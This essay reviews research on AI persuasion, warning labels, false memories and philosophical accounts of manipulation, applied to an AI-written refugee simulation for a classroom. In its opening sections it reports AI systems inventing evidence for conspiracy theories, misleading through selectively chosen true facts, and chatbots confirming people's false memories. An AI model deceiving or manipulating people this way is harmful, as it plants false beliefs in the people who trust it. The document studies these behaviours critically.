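Without the constraint, the model was about as good at spreading false beliefs as at correcting them. People rated its arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger than its arguments against them, and found it more collaborative when it argued for them. After the AI invented evidence that the government sprays chemicals from planes to control people's behaviour, one participant went from 49% to 99% sure that this was true.

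The truth constraint cut the effect of arguing for conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds and barely changed the effect of arguing against them. This was partly because the constrained model didn't try to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and it often ended up arguing against the theory once it began listing accurate facts.

In the other 85%, it still had almost two-thirds of its usual effect by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. For example, a model could output the true statement that a government once ran secret experiments on its citizens, and leave the listener to conclude that it still does.

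Corrections made straight after the conversation worked well. After arguing for a theory, the AI system admitted that it had misled the participant and rebutted its own false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. The participant who had been 99% sure about the planes ended at 10%. These results don't show whether corrections would work as well on people who had believed the falsehood for a month.

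In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in conspiracy theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. People were more careful in public. When the researchers asked them to write a social media post and say whether they would share it, arguments for a conspiracy theory had much less effect than arguments against one.

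A truth constraint is harder to apply to a simulation than to an argument. The family, the guard and the suitcase are all invented, so a rule against false statements would either forbid the whole scene or cover only the few facts that characters mention, leaving the choice of events unrestricted. The border town with the overwhelmed clinic and the family with the brutal guard could both pass a fact-check, and a correction that lists false claims would have little to list for either. Telling the system to keep events, such as border guards mistreating families, close to their real frequency might be more useful, but the requester would need reliable figures.

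### Outside the laboratory

Sceptics accept that AI systems persuade people in experiments but doubt that this matters much elsewhere. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use this technology, so we should be able to see it working, but we can't. Tadepalli's explanation, given in the essay's subtitle, is that "AIs can out-debate you, but they can't make you listen". Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reaches a similar conclusion but warns that measuring how persuasive current systems are is surprisingly hard.

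Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks that getting people's attention is the hard part. Researchers pay participants to talk to a chatbot, but few voters would spend 15 minutes discussing tax policy with one unpaid. AI persuasion is cheaper than traditional methods, but hardly by enough to transform an election. Simon cites an estimate of $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

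Hackenburg and colleagues raise the same difficulty about their own results. They point out that the number of people who see a message usually varies far more than its persuasiveness, so reach may matter more.

The sceptics are probably right about mass campaigns for now, but the lack of visible effects is weaker evidence than it sounds. If AI persuasion changed election results by half a percentage point, the change would be very hard to notice among everything else that affects a vote. The experiments also mostly measured the effect of a single conversation, while people might talk to the same system every day.

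Their argument offers no reassurance about classrooms or compulsory training sessions, where nobody can leave. Players of an absorbing game give it their attention willingly, perhaps for dozens of hours. All these settings are closer to the conditions of the experiments than to those of a political advertisement.

### Voices, faces and headsets

Participants in these AI experiments all read and typed, and none met an AI character through a headset. Adding the experiments' effects to those of virtual reality would therefore be guesswork. A character who looks the student in the eye might be more persuasive than text, but the virtual scenery might distract the student from what the character says.

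Research on video gives only a rough idea of how persuasive an immersive AI character might be. Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent studies in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text. In another study, good listening during a video conversation didn't make the speaker more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues also think face-to-face meetings may work differently, since rapport and the speaker's standing matter more there. A realistic character in a headset might be more like a face-to-face meeting than a video, but that needs testing.

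The chatbots in these experiments also argued openly that a policy was good or a theory was true, so people knew what they were being asked to believe. In a simulation, the claim may come from a character with his own motives. If the smuggler says that visa applications always fail, the student could take this as a sales pitch, a rule of the game or a fact about the world. To find out which, researchers could assign students to a scripted or an AI smuggler, on a laptop or in a headset, and ask them a few months later how often visa applications succeed.

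## Does knowing it is a simulation protect the participant?

A student who hears the smuggler claim that visa applications always fail knows that he is a character in a lesson, but how much that helps her depends on what else she knows. Her teacher could tell her that an AI system wrote the scene, that the events never happened, that the lesson is meant to change her view of refugees, or that a particular organisation is behind it. In two sets of experiments, telling people that an AI system's political arguments were meant to persuade them roughly halved the arguments' effect, while telling them that the arguments came from an AI system made almost no difference. People can also pick up false beliefs from stories they know are fiction.

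### Labels that name the AI

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read a message written by GPT-4o in favour of a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that the author was an expert AI model, others that it was a human policy expert, and the rest nothing. On average, support for the policy rose by 9.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. About 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it, but their views changed by almost exactly as much as those of people who saw no label.

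A label also failed to reduce persuasion in live conversations. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. People who saw no label moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position, while a group that saw an "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout it moved 13.1 points. Nearly everyone in the labelled group remembered the label afterwards, but it gave them no new information, because at least 98% of the people in every group knew that they had been talking to a chatbot.

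That can't be the whole explanation, since readers in the first experiment often couldn't tell who had written the message. Without a label, 39% thought a person had written it and 31% thought an AI system had. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that people accept a factual, well-argued message whoever wrote it, and that a label might matter more for a message with a personal, human tone.

A refugee's story is personal, but there is little evidence on how labels affect stories. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) showed people one of two very short stories by an AI system and credited it to a human writer, to the AI system or to nobody. The 254 people in the analysis thought the AI system had spent about 6 minutes on its story and the human writer almost two and a half hours, yet they didn't rate the story significantly lower when the label named the AI. Of the 300 people recruited,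 14% couldn't correctly say who the author was supposed to be just after reading about 200 words. People may forget a label shown at the start of an hour-long simulation before it ends.

Some earlier experiments did find a penalty for AI authorship. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI system instead of a person. But people can call an argument weak and still be persuaded by it, so experiments that measure opinions before and after people see the argument are a better guide to its effect.

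Learning that an AI system wrote something can still upset people. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), readers often felt that using AI for an emotional or personal text broke a social expectation, and they judged the writer more harshly the more the AI had contributed. People may be more forgiving when they can see a good reason for using AI. In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making*, Overney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn 2,480 comments about new school boundaries into 124 first-person stories, each combining several people's experiences. Local residents broadly accepted this because there was so much feedback to summarise, but participants in a separate experiment were more critical. The stories linked to the original comments, but only 12% of users looked at any.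 If a teacher links a character's lines to real testimony, probably few students will check it.

### Warnings about the aim

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave a third group the same AI label along with the chatbot's actual instructions. These people could read which policy the chatbot would argue for, how it would try to persuade them, and that it was supposed to hide this goal. They moved only 6.3 points, about half as far as the other two groups. They also argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, though they were not significantly angrier. They didn't end the conversation early, and they wrote slightly more messages than people who had seen no label. Because the instructions revealed the aim, the method and the concealment together, the experiment can't show which of these made people more resistant.

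A vaguer warning also seems to work. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked to an AI system about housing or another political issue. Some first read a few sentences explaining that language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate and may present only one side. Without a warning, people moved about 8 points toward the AI's position. Warnings reduced this shift by 48%. Some people in the second experiment were also told which way the AI would argue, but this gave them no detectable extra protection.

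The warnings didn't significantly reduce people's trust in generative AI as a whole. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warnings made people wary of political persuasion in particular. They haven't tested whether the warnings would also make people resist an AI system trying to correct a mistake. This concerns teachers because a student who is wary of the refugee lesson may also dismiss the parts that are true.

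Warnings don't work against every kind of influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable. Some saw a banner throughout the chat saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Others saw a version which added that this can harm relationships and well-being. Both groups trusted the chatbot less than people who saw no banner, but they were about as convinced that they had been in the right and no more willing to apologise or make amends. The study can't rule out a small benefit, but it found nothing like the halving in the political experiments.

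The banner's vague wording probably isn't the reason, because the general warning about political persuasion was vague too. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that a warning changes what people think of the chatbot, while flattery works by making them feel understood, a feeling that none of the study's labels reduced.

A simulation can influence a student through what its characters argue and through what happens to her. If she knows the lesson's aim, she can question the smuggler's claim that visa applications always fail. But knowing the aim may not change how she feels about guards after one has tipped her bag into the mud. A warning before the lesson should therefore protect her more against the arguments than against the effects of the experience. Researchers still need to test this, because all these experiments used ordinary chats.

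### Naming the sponsor

The fourth thing a participant can know is who is behind the simulation, and this has the least evidence from AI systems. Everyone in the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr knew that the chat came from a campaign promoting the policy. Participants who were told nothing else, except in some cases an AI label, still moved by about 13 points. The experiment had no comparison group that was unaware of the campaign, so it can't show how much knowing about it helped, but this knowledge clearly didn't stop the chatbot from persuading people.

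Drawing on research about sponsored Facebook posts, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that disclosure helps when it reveals an intention people hadn't noticed, and adds little when the intention is obvious. If so, the value of naming a simulation's sponsor depends on what the name reveals about the sponsor's intention. A student who learns that a refugee charity paid for the simulation can guess what the charity hopes she will think, but she may learn nothing about a sponsor's aims from a neutral name like "Institute for Border Studies".

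Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, proposes requiring virtual spokespeople to say when they are promoting something and name the sponsor. That would at least put the information in the scene itself, where people are less likely to have forgotten it. But sponsors have a reason to resist, because people in the British experiment who saw the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted tougher penalties for the campaign.

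### Remembering the event, forgetting the source

A participant who knows that the events are invented may not remember this later. Psychologists call this source confusion: remembering something but being wrong about where it came from. A month after a simulation in which a driver takes a family's money and never comes back, a student might believe she saw the story on the news. *Using Visual Cues to Prevent Memory Confusion* (Petiot, Sauzéon and Dragicevic, 2025) explains that people work out a memory's source quickly and unconsciously, from its content and from what they already know. They are more likely to mix up sources that resemble each other. For example, television viewers make more of these mistakes when a programme blends news with fiction that looks similar.

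Scenes in a headset resemble real life more closely than scenes on a screen. In *The human source memory system struggles to distinguish virtual reality and reality*, Rubo, Messerli and Munsch showed 19 people toy animals on a table, 3D models of them in a headset, or the same models on a monitor. The participants knew they would have to say where they had seen each one. Although they all knew while wearing the headset that the animals weren't really there, they later confused the headset with reality in 17% of cases, compared with 11% for the monitor. Their confident answers were most often wrong for animals they had seen in the headset.

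Petiot and colleagues found four such studies of virtual reality, with error rates from 17% to 27%. In a fifth study, which used augmented reality (virtual objects added to a view of the real surroundings), people did little better than guessing unless they could handle the objects. Two things make these results less alarming. In three of the five studies, people more often remembered a real object as virtual than a virtual object as real. It is also much easier to misremember whether a toy animal was real than to believe that one has fled a war.

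Better graphics could lead more people to mistake virtual memories for real ones. Bonnail, Frommel and colleagues (2024), in *Was it Real or Virtual?*, found that people use flaws such as poor rendering to recognise virtual memories. As these flaws disappear, designers could mark virtual objects deliberately, for instance by making them glow or showing them in a single colour. Petiot and colleagues plan to test whether such marks prevent confusion. The marks would also make a simulated border guard less frightening, so a teacher who wants a realistic scene may not want them.

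People are safer when they already know the truth. In *Misinformation in Virtual Reality*, Brown, Bailenson and Hancock describe a simulation, built by Stanford students for a course, in which the teaching staff walked on the moon, heard a noise behind them, and turned to see a film crew's cameras, lights and snacks. The staff found it jarring, but none of them now believes that NASA faked the moon landing. Few sixteen-year-olds know as much about asylum procedures as these teachers knew about the moon landing. Brown and colleagues also say it is still an open question whether knowing that a virtual experience is false protects people from believing it.

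### Memories of things that never happened

Bailenson and Kathryn Segovia tested children's memories in an earlier experiment. They randomly divided 55 preschool and elementary school children into four groups. One group saw a virtual version of themselves doing something they had never done, such as swimming with whales. Another saw a virtual version of a different child, a third only imagined the event, and a fourth did nothing. The researchers asked the children about the event beforehand, immediately afterwards and about five days later.

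Elementary school children who saw themselves in virtual reality developed more false memories than those who did nothing, but so did those who only imagined the event, so false memories don't require a headset. Preschoolers were equally likely to develop false memories in every group. These results are only suggestive because each group had about 14 children, split across two age ranges. Sixteen-year-olds may also be much less vulnerable.

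Adults can also form false memories after seeing AI-generated pictures. In *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024), 200 people looked at 24 photographs, played Pac-Man for two minutes, and then saw a second set. Depending on the group, an AI system had edited half of the pictures, turned them into short videos, or both. For example, it added a military vehicle to one photograph. The researchers then asked participants what had been in the originals.

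| Second set of pictures | Share of false memories |
|---|---|
| The same photographs | 19% |
| AI videos of the same photographs | 24% |
| AI-edited photographs | 31% |
| AI videos of edited photographs | 39% |

The second set carried a label saying that AI had enhanced the pictures. Since every group saw such a label, the experiment can't show whether it helped, but it didn't prevent the errors. The label also didn't say what the AI had changed, so people couldn't use it to correct a particular memory.

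Chatbots can have a similar effect. In 2024, several of the same researchers had 200 people watch a video of a crime and then answer questions, some of them misleading. People questioned by a language-model chatbot formed about 1.7 times as many false memories as people who answered the same questions in a written survey. The chatbot tended to confirm their mistakes and elaborate on them. A character in a simulation could reinforce a false memory by accident if a student misremembers an earlier scene and the character agrees.

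Participants can also forget which ideas were their own. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, had 184 people think of solutions to problems such as plastic waste and write a sentence about each, sometimes with a chatbot's help. A week later, people were worst at remembering where an idea had come from when they had done one of the two steps themselves and used the chatbot for the other. If the chatbot had supplied the idea and the person had written the sentence, the odds of a correct answer were 95% lower than when the person had done both. Someone who would otherwise be right 95% of the time would then be right about half the time. People in the study also overestimated how accurate their answers were.

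A label identifying a simulation is particularly weak protection in co-written stories such as those of the As-If Machine. Participants know at the time that the software is suggesting words, but a week later they may remember a suggestion they accepted as their own idea.

### False facts in honest fiction

Fiction creates a further problem because much of what it contains is true. Readers of a novel set in Paris may know that the heroine is invented but reasonably assume that the city's geography is accurate. In 2003, the psychologist Elizabeth Marsh and colleagues had students read short stories in which characters made false claims about the world. On a later general-knowledge test, students who had read a false claim were more likely to give it as their answer, and many thought they had known it before reading the story.

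Marsh and Lisa Fazio then warned readers that the stories contained errors, but the warning didn't help. Requiring readers to press a key each time they noticed an error reduced their reliance on the false facts but didn't eliminate it. Apparently readers can check a story as they go, but only do so when something keeps reminding them.

A notice that "all events and characters are fictional" would therefore do little to stop the student from believing the smuggler's claim about visas. She knows that he is invented, but his claim could still be true. It would be more useful to tell her which parts of the story are accurate, or to stop after the scene and have the class look up the real figures.

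### What debriefing can undo

Researchers who deceive participants usually tell them the truth afterwards. Gallegos et al. and Ibrahim et al. both did so, but only after the last question, so their results don't show whether learning the truth undid any effects of the deception.

Older experiments give reasons to doubt that this knowledge protects participants. In 1975, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard had people try to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and gave them scores that had nothing to do with their answers. Even after learning that the scores were fake, people given high scores rated their own ability higher than people given low scores did. This effect mostly disappeared when the debriefing also explained why first impressions tend to persist after people learn that the evidence for them was false.

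A later experiment by Craig Anderson, Lepper and Ross is closer to the refugee lesson. People read two case histories suggesting that risk-takers make better firefighters or, for other participants, worse ones. The researchers then revealed that they had made both cases up. People still tended to believe what the cases had suggested, perhaps because they had thought of reasons it would be true. A student who has worked out why border guards might be brutal will still have her explanation after the teacher reminds her that this guard was invented.

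Corrections tend to work better when they offer something to replace the false belief. In 1994, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave people a series of reports about a warehouse fire. Participants first read that there were paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and later that the closet had been empty. Many still blamed the paint and gas, but fewer did if they also learned of another cause, such as arson. This may help explain why the AI system in the conspiracy experiments, which rebutted its own claims, could reverse the beliefs it had created.

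A good debriefing for the refugee lesson would therefore give the students real figures on visa applications and evidence of how guards usually behave. It should happen before they leave the room, while they still remember which scenes the information corrects. The teacher can only correct errors they know about, and these are harder to find when an AI system has written a different story for each student.

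### The most useful thing to disclose

If the teacher can tell her class only one thing beforehand, the evidence favours telling them that she hopes the simulation will change how they see refugees and that someone chose its events with that in mind. She should still say that an AI system wrote it, because students may feel deceived if they find out later, but knowing that alone probably won't make them harder to persuade.

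Disclosing the aim has limits too. In the political experiments, the views of people who knew the aim still shifted about half as far as those of people who didn't. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect such notices to become less effective as people get used to them, and a dishonest requester can misstate the aim. A notice also helps less in a compulsory lesson, because the student can't leave.

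## Where does teaching end and manipulation begin?

The refugee simulation may be unfair even if the teacher tells her class what she hopes it will do. She could say that she wants more sympathy for refugees and then present an invented massacre as real. A colleague with the same aim could keep quiet about it and show only typical, accurate scenes. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what makes influence manipulative, and each is wrong about some simulations. But the accounts describe different faults, and a teacher can check for most of them before the lesson.

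### Getting past a person's reason

One common idea is that manipulators bypass reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) illustrates this with subliminal advertising as people usually imagine it. A message flashes past too quickly to notice, and the viewer buys a drink without thinking about it.

Very little in the refugee simulation works like that. The student sees and hears the guard and thinks about how to answer. On a strict reading of "bypass", even a simulation full of lies would not count as manipulation, because students reason about the lies. The strict reading applies better to virtual bodies, which might change someone's attitudes without giving her anything to reason about.

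On a looser reading, manipulation is any influence that works through something other than reasons. This condemns far too much. Graphic pictures of diseased lungs on a cigarette packet, asking a bully to imagine being the victim, and every war film would all be manipulative. A defender could answer that feelings are sometimes good reasons, but would then have to work out which feelings, and the account was supposed to settle that.

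The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that playing on people's emotions in a drama may not be wrong at all. That seems right for a student who has agreed to take part in one, because she expects it to frighten her. But she hasn't agreed to leave with a false belief about real border guards.

Massimo Renzo, one of the philosophers in the survey, has a more promising version, in which manipulators exploit a person's reasoning so that she responds badly to the reasons she has. This describes the rigged visa applications well. A student who tries the legal route three times and fails each time draws a sensible conclusion, and the author is counting on that.

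### False beliefs and misplaced feelings

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, treats manipulation as an attempt to lead someone astray by moving one of three "levers" (the person's beliefs, desires and emotions) away from its ideal setting. Ideally, beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what the person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it.

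Under this account, one of two equally moving simulations can be manipulative and the other not. In one of Noggle's examples, someone describes starving children in Rwanda in vivid detail so that the listener will give their suffering its proper weight. That isn't manipulation. In another, Jack and Jill are arguing about whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jack reminds Jill that she may lose her job. Her anxiety is reasonable, but it has nothing to do with the holidays, and Jack is using it to get his way. By the same standard, the teacher may make her students sad about families who have lost their homes, but she may not use sadness about something else to influence them.

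Noggle lets the person doing the influencing decide what the ideal settings are. This account models manipulation on lying. Just as someone who says something false but believes it hasn't lied, someone who stirs up fear that she sincerely thinks is appropriate hasn't manipulated anyone. One advantage of this account is that people can always tell whether they are breaking the rule against manipulation.

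This is the account's weakest point for simulations. On this account, a teacher who sincerely but wrongly believes that nearly all border guards are brutal, and fills the lesson with brutal guards, hasn't acted manipulatively. Neither has an anti-immigration group that honestly believes its picture of the overwhelmed border town. Noggle accepts this kind of result. In his example, a sincere racist who spreads racial fear does something very wrong, but the wrong isn't manipulation. Yet the people most eager to order a simulation will often be the most convinced of its message, and students would go through the same scenes whether or not the author believed in them.

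Other philosophers ask whether the resulting belief or feeling is actually faulty, regardless of what the influencer thinks. A sincere fanatic can therefore count as a manipulator. But this test requires someone to decide how much sympathy for refugees is correct, which is the question the class was going to discuss.

### Influence that stays hidden

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The selection of details in a simulation fits this definition. If the author cut a helpful official from the script, a student inside the story has no way of noticing that he is missing.

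In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) argues that manipulation can also be open. In an example borrowed from Anne Barnhill, a father doesn't want his daughter to visit New York. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. She may know what he is doing. In the refugee simulation, the dying uncle could just as openly tell the student that people like him will keep dying if she ever votes to admit fewer refugees. Those who think manipulation must be hidden can reply that someone who sees the pressure and gives in has made her own choice, though for a bad reason. That reply is less convincing when the person is a sixteen-year-old student whose teacher is watching.

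Klenk also objects that on this account manipulation disappears as soon as the target notices it. If one student works out that the visa applications can't succeed and her neighbour doesn't, the simulation's author has manipulated only the neighbour, despite doing the same thing to both. People might also conclude that the remedy is to teach the public to be more alert and leave the manipulators alone. The experiments on warnings give another reason for doubt, since knowing an AI system's aim only partly protected people.

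### Not caring whether the method gives reasons

Klenk's own proposal is that manipulation is careless influence. It has two conditions:

1. The manipulator uses some method to get another person to do, think or feel something.
2. The manipulator doesn't care whether that method shows the person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

To apply this, one can ask whether the person using a method would have chosen it even if it didn't show people any reasons. For example, the developers of a meditation app might send reminders because they help users see why pausing is worthwhile, or only because they increase use of the app. The reminders are manipulative in the second case, even if the wording is the same.

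Suppose a teacher's simulation includes a scene in which a family waits all night for a bus that never comes. She is teaching if she chose the scene because it shows why families turn to smugglers, but manipulating if she chose it because it made last year's class cry and would have kept it whatever it showed.

This account applies well to AI systems, which may not have intentions in the ordinary sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries many versions of a website and keeps whichever one gets people to do what its owner wants. A system instructed to raise students' sympathy scores could likewise test ten versions of the border guard and keep the one that raised scores the most. This would count as manipulation if nobody cared why that version worked, even if nobody wanted to mislead the students.

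Klenk accepts, though, that the account makes many sales pitches manipulative, along with much of what parents do with small children, and answers that manipulation isn't always wrong. A teacher who dims the lights to quieten the class would probably count as manipulative too. A school using the account to identify manipulation would therefore still need some other way to decide which manipulation to forbid. The account also doesn't count a sincere fanatic as manipulative, because the fanatic cares very much about showing people reasons but is wrong about what they are.

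### A list of mechanisms for AI systems

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, wrote their account for AI systems. Most of them worked at Google DeepMind. They call an AI system's output manipulative if it meets three conditions:

- It is likely to change or reinforce someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour.
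- It does so by exploiting mental shortcuts and biases, or by misrepresenting information.
- It is likely to undermine the person's ability to make her own decisions.

One can apply this test to a scene without having to establish intent on the part of the teacher or the software. El-Sayed and colleagues also separate harm caused by the process of persuasion from harm caused by its outcome. Fair persuasion can still lead to harm, for instance if someone gives good reasons for serving a child a nutritious meal and nobody knows that the child is allergic to it.

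They then rank six mechanisms by how likely they are to do harm as part of the process:

| Risk | Mechanism | What it might look like in the refugee simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Deception and lack of transparency | A made-up report presented as real |
| Higher | Manipulative strategies, such as fearmongering and threats | One atrocity presented as a trend |
| Intermediate | Human-like features | A character with a face, a voice and a past |
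| Intermediate | Building trust and rapport | A guide who flatters the student |
| Intermediate | Arranging the choices, including cherry-picking | A script with no legal route |
| Lower | Personalisation | A family that resembles the student's own |

The ranking doesn't transfer well to simulations. A character like Amina has nearly all the human-like features on the list, but everyone knows she is a character, and her answers may be accurate. Cherry-picking is probably the main way simulations mislead people, yet it is in the middle of the ranking. Fear is near the top, although a story about fleeing a war would be inaccurate if nobody in it were afraid.

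El-Sayed and colleagues write mainly about text and offer the ranking only to help decide which problems to work on first. They also warn that personalisation can make the more harmful mechanisms work better.

### When teaching becomes indoctrination

Philosophers of education have had a similar debate about indoctrination. An author can manipulate someone in a single scene, but indoctrination has more to do with how pupils hold a belief afterwards and whether they can still question it. *Indoctrination* (Ranalli, 2022) divides theories of indoctrination into those about what teachers teach, how they teach it, and what results. Other theories focus on what the teacher intends.

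If manipulation depends on a lesson's content, a lesson becomes suspect when it promotes controversial moral or political views. Almost any lesson on migration would then be suspect, however fair. A lesson that drilled pupils in true facts without giving reasons for any of them would be acceptable.

*The Limits of Indoctrination Talk* (2026), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, describes tests based on how pupils come to believe something. One is whether the teacher bypasses their rational capacities. Pupils can learn a lot from a field trip even though it contains no arguments, so a simulation doesn't fail this test merely because nobody in it offers one. Whether it fails depends on whether its scenes are good evidence, and a scene is good evidence only if it resembles what really happens.

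Another test is whether pupils can think critically about the subject later. Suppose a pupil leaves the simulation convinced that she understands asylum because she has "been there", and dismisses every statistic that doesn't fit what she saw. That looks like indoctrination, even if all the scenes were accurate. The teacher could check for this by presenting conflicting evidence a week later. This check isn't enough on its own, because a stubborn pupil may dismiss evidence even after an excellent lesson.

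The philosopher I. A. Snook focused on the teacher's intention, arguing that teachers indoctrinate if they want pupils to believe something regardless of the evidence. Burtt (2007), in *Intention Is Not Enough*, prefers Thomas Green's account, in which the sign of indoctrination is that people hold a belief without regard to the evidence. Casement (1983), in *Another Look At Indoctrination*, also denies that intention is necessary, and complains that the debate neglects what the learner experiences.

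These criticisms are stronger when an AI system writes the lesson. A teacher may sincerely want an open discussion but hand out thirty AI-written stories she hasn't read, all of which portray officials as cruel. If indoctrination required intent, she couldn't have indoctrinated anyone.

### What only experience can teach

All these accounts present strong feelings mainly as a risk, but a person may be able to learn some things only by experiencing them. The philosopher L. A. Paul develops this idea in *Transformative Experience* (2014). It builds on Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like.

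Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches someone something she couldn't have learned without that kind of experience. It is personally transformative if it changes her deeply, including what she cares about most. Having a first child is often transformative in both ways.

Fleeing a war very probably involves feelings as well as facts. If so, students who read only figures miss feelings that can be part of what they need to learn. A teacher who frightens them a little may be giving them more to reason about rather than bypassing their reason.

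The obvious reply is that Mary sees real red, while the student only experiences a simulation. The student sits in a warm classroom and knows that nobody will die and that class will end at eleven. She learns what the simulation is like, and the simulation shows what its author thinks fleeing is like. If an AI system wrote it, that system has never fled anything and has learned about fleeing from what people have written.

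Abbasian's *Virtual Reality in Medical Education* raises similar doubts about training doctors in headsets, and asks who decides which experiences, and whose bodies, are worth simulating. Simulated patients come back to life, and trainees can replay a dilemma until they get it right. This may hide one of medicine's hardest lessons, that some choices can't be undone. A student who can restart a simulation after trusting the wrong driver may miss the same lesson.

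This reply weakens the case for simulations but doesn't defeat it. An author's idea of an experience can be more or less accurate, and others can check it. Abbasian describes a suit from the MIT AgeLab that restricts the wearer's movement, sight and hearing to imitate old age. Its makers could compare the blurred vision it produces with the eyesight of eighty-year-olds. People who have fled their countries could try the refugee simulation and point out what is wrong. They would probably disagree with each other, since leaving by plane with savings isn't much like leaving on foot.

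If the class has four minutes to agree on what to pack, the students really are deciding in a hurry without knowing enough. So the simulation can probably teach them something true about hurried decisions, but much less about terror or losing a home.

A student could learn from a perfect simulation exactly what it is like to flee and still have no idea how many families do, or how many children the school in the border town can take. Simulating the town too would show her what life is like there, but wouldn't necessarily give her those numbers. One person's experience is relevant to a policy, but the policy affects other people too.

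### The refugee lesson, one change at a time

Suppose the teacher starts with a fair version. She tells the class what she hopes for and who made the simulation. She bases the family on several true stories and uses official figures to set the odds of getting a visa. Any student can stop and read a written version instead. The table shows which accounts of manipulation would cover each of six changes to this lesson.

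| Change | Bypassing reason (strict) | Noggle | Hidden influence | Klenk | El-Sayed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An invented statistic | No | Yes, if she knows it is false | Yes | Yes, if she doesn't care whether it is true | Yes |
| An unrepresentative family | No | Yes, if she means it to mislead | Yes | Yes, if she cares only that it is moving | Probably |
| Choices rigged to fail | No | Yes, if she knows the odds are wrong | Yes | Yes, if she doesn't care about the real odds | Yes |
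| A concealed sponsor | No | Yes, if she thinks it is relevant | Yes | Not if the scenes give good reasons | Yes |
| Use of a pupil's private grief | Arguably | Yes, if she knows it is beside the point | Only if the pupil is unaware | Yes, if she cares only that it works | Yes |
| No way to stop | No | No | No | Not by itself | No |

Between two scenes, the students read a caption saying that 95% of visa applications fail, a number the teacher made up. This is a lie, and only the strict version of bypassing reason fails to classify it as manipulation. The case is less clear if the AI system invented the number and the teacher believed it. She hasn't lied, but the students are just as misinformed. Whether she was careless depends on why she didn't check.

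**An unrepresentative family.** In this version every detail is true, but the teacher has chosen one of the unluckiest families she could find. Three of its children died on the way. She may have a good purpose, such as showing how badly things can go, but she is wrong to let the class think the family is typical. One sentence telling them it isn't would largely fix the problem.

She might reply that every simulation has to be about some family, so no choice of family can be manipulative. But having to choose a family doesn't excuse choosing one in order to mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence with the example of a crowded underground train. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle Jones to bump a rival out of the door to make him late for a job interview.

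**Choices rigged to fail.** The students can apply for a visa, but the software rejects every application, even though some real families in this position succeed. Philosophers sometimes distinguish between manipulating a person and manipulating her situation. Rigging the choices does both, because the author arranges the student's situation in the story to change what she believes about real life. This is worse than the caption in one respect, because the student can look up a statistic but is unlikely to check something she thinks she found out for herself. If families like this one really were always refused, the same code would be accurate and there would be nothing wrong with it.

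**A concealed sponsor.** A charity that campaigns for higher admissions paid for the simulation and approved the scenes, and the teacher keeps this from the class. If the charity chose accurate scenes because they show good reasons, Klenk's account does not count this as manipulation. That seems too lenient, because students who knew about the charity might have asked what it left out. Noggle counts a fundraiser's silence about where the donations go as manipulation, since donors would want to know, and the sponsor's identity is relevant to students in much the same way.

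**A pupil's private grief.** School records show that one girl's brother died last winter, so the software gives her character a little brother who dies at the border. Such deaths happen, so a fact-checker would find no error. But much of what she feels will be about her own brother, as Jill's anxiety was about her job. Telling her beforehand that the software had used her records would remove the hidden influence without making the scene acceptable. Personalisation ranks lowest in El-Sayed and colleagues' list, though they note that it can make fearmongering more effective on someone prone to anxiety. Most people would probably find this the worst of the six changes, partly because it is cruel as well as manipulative.

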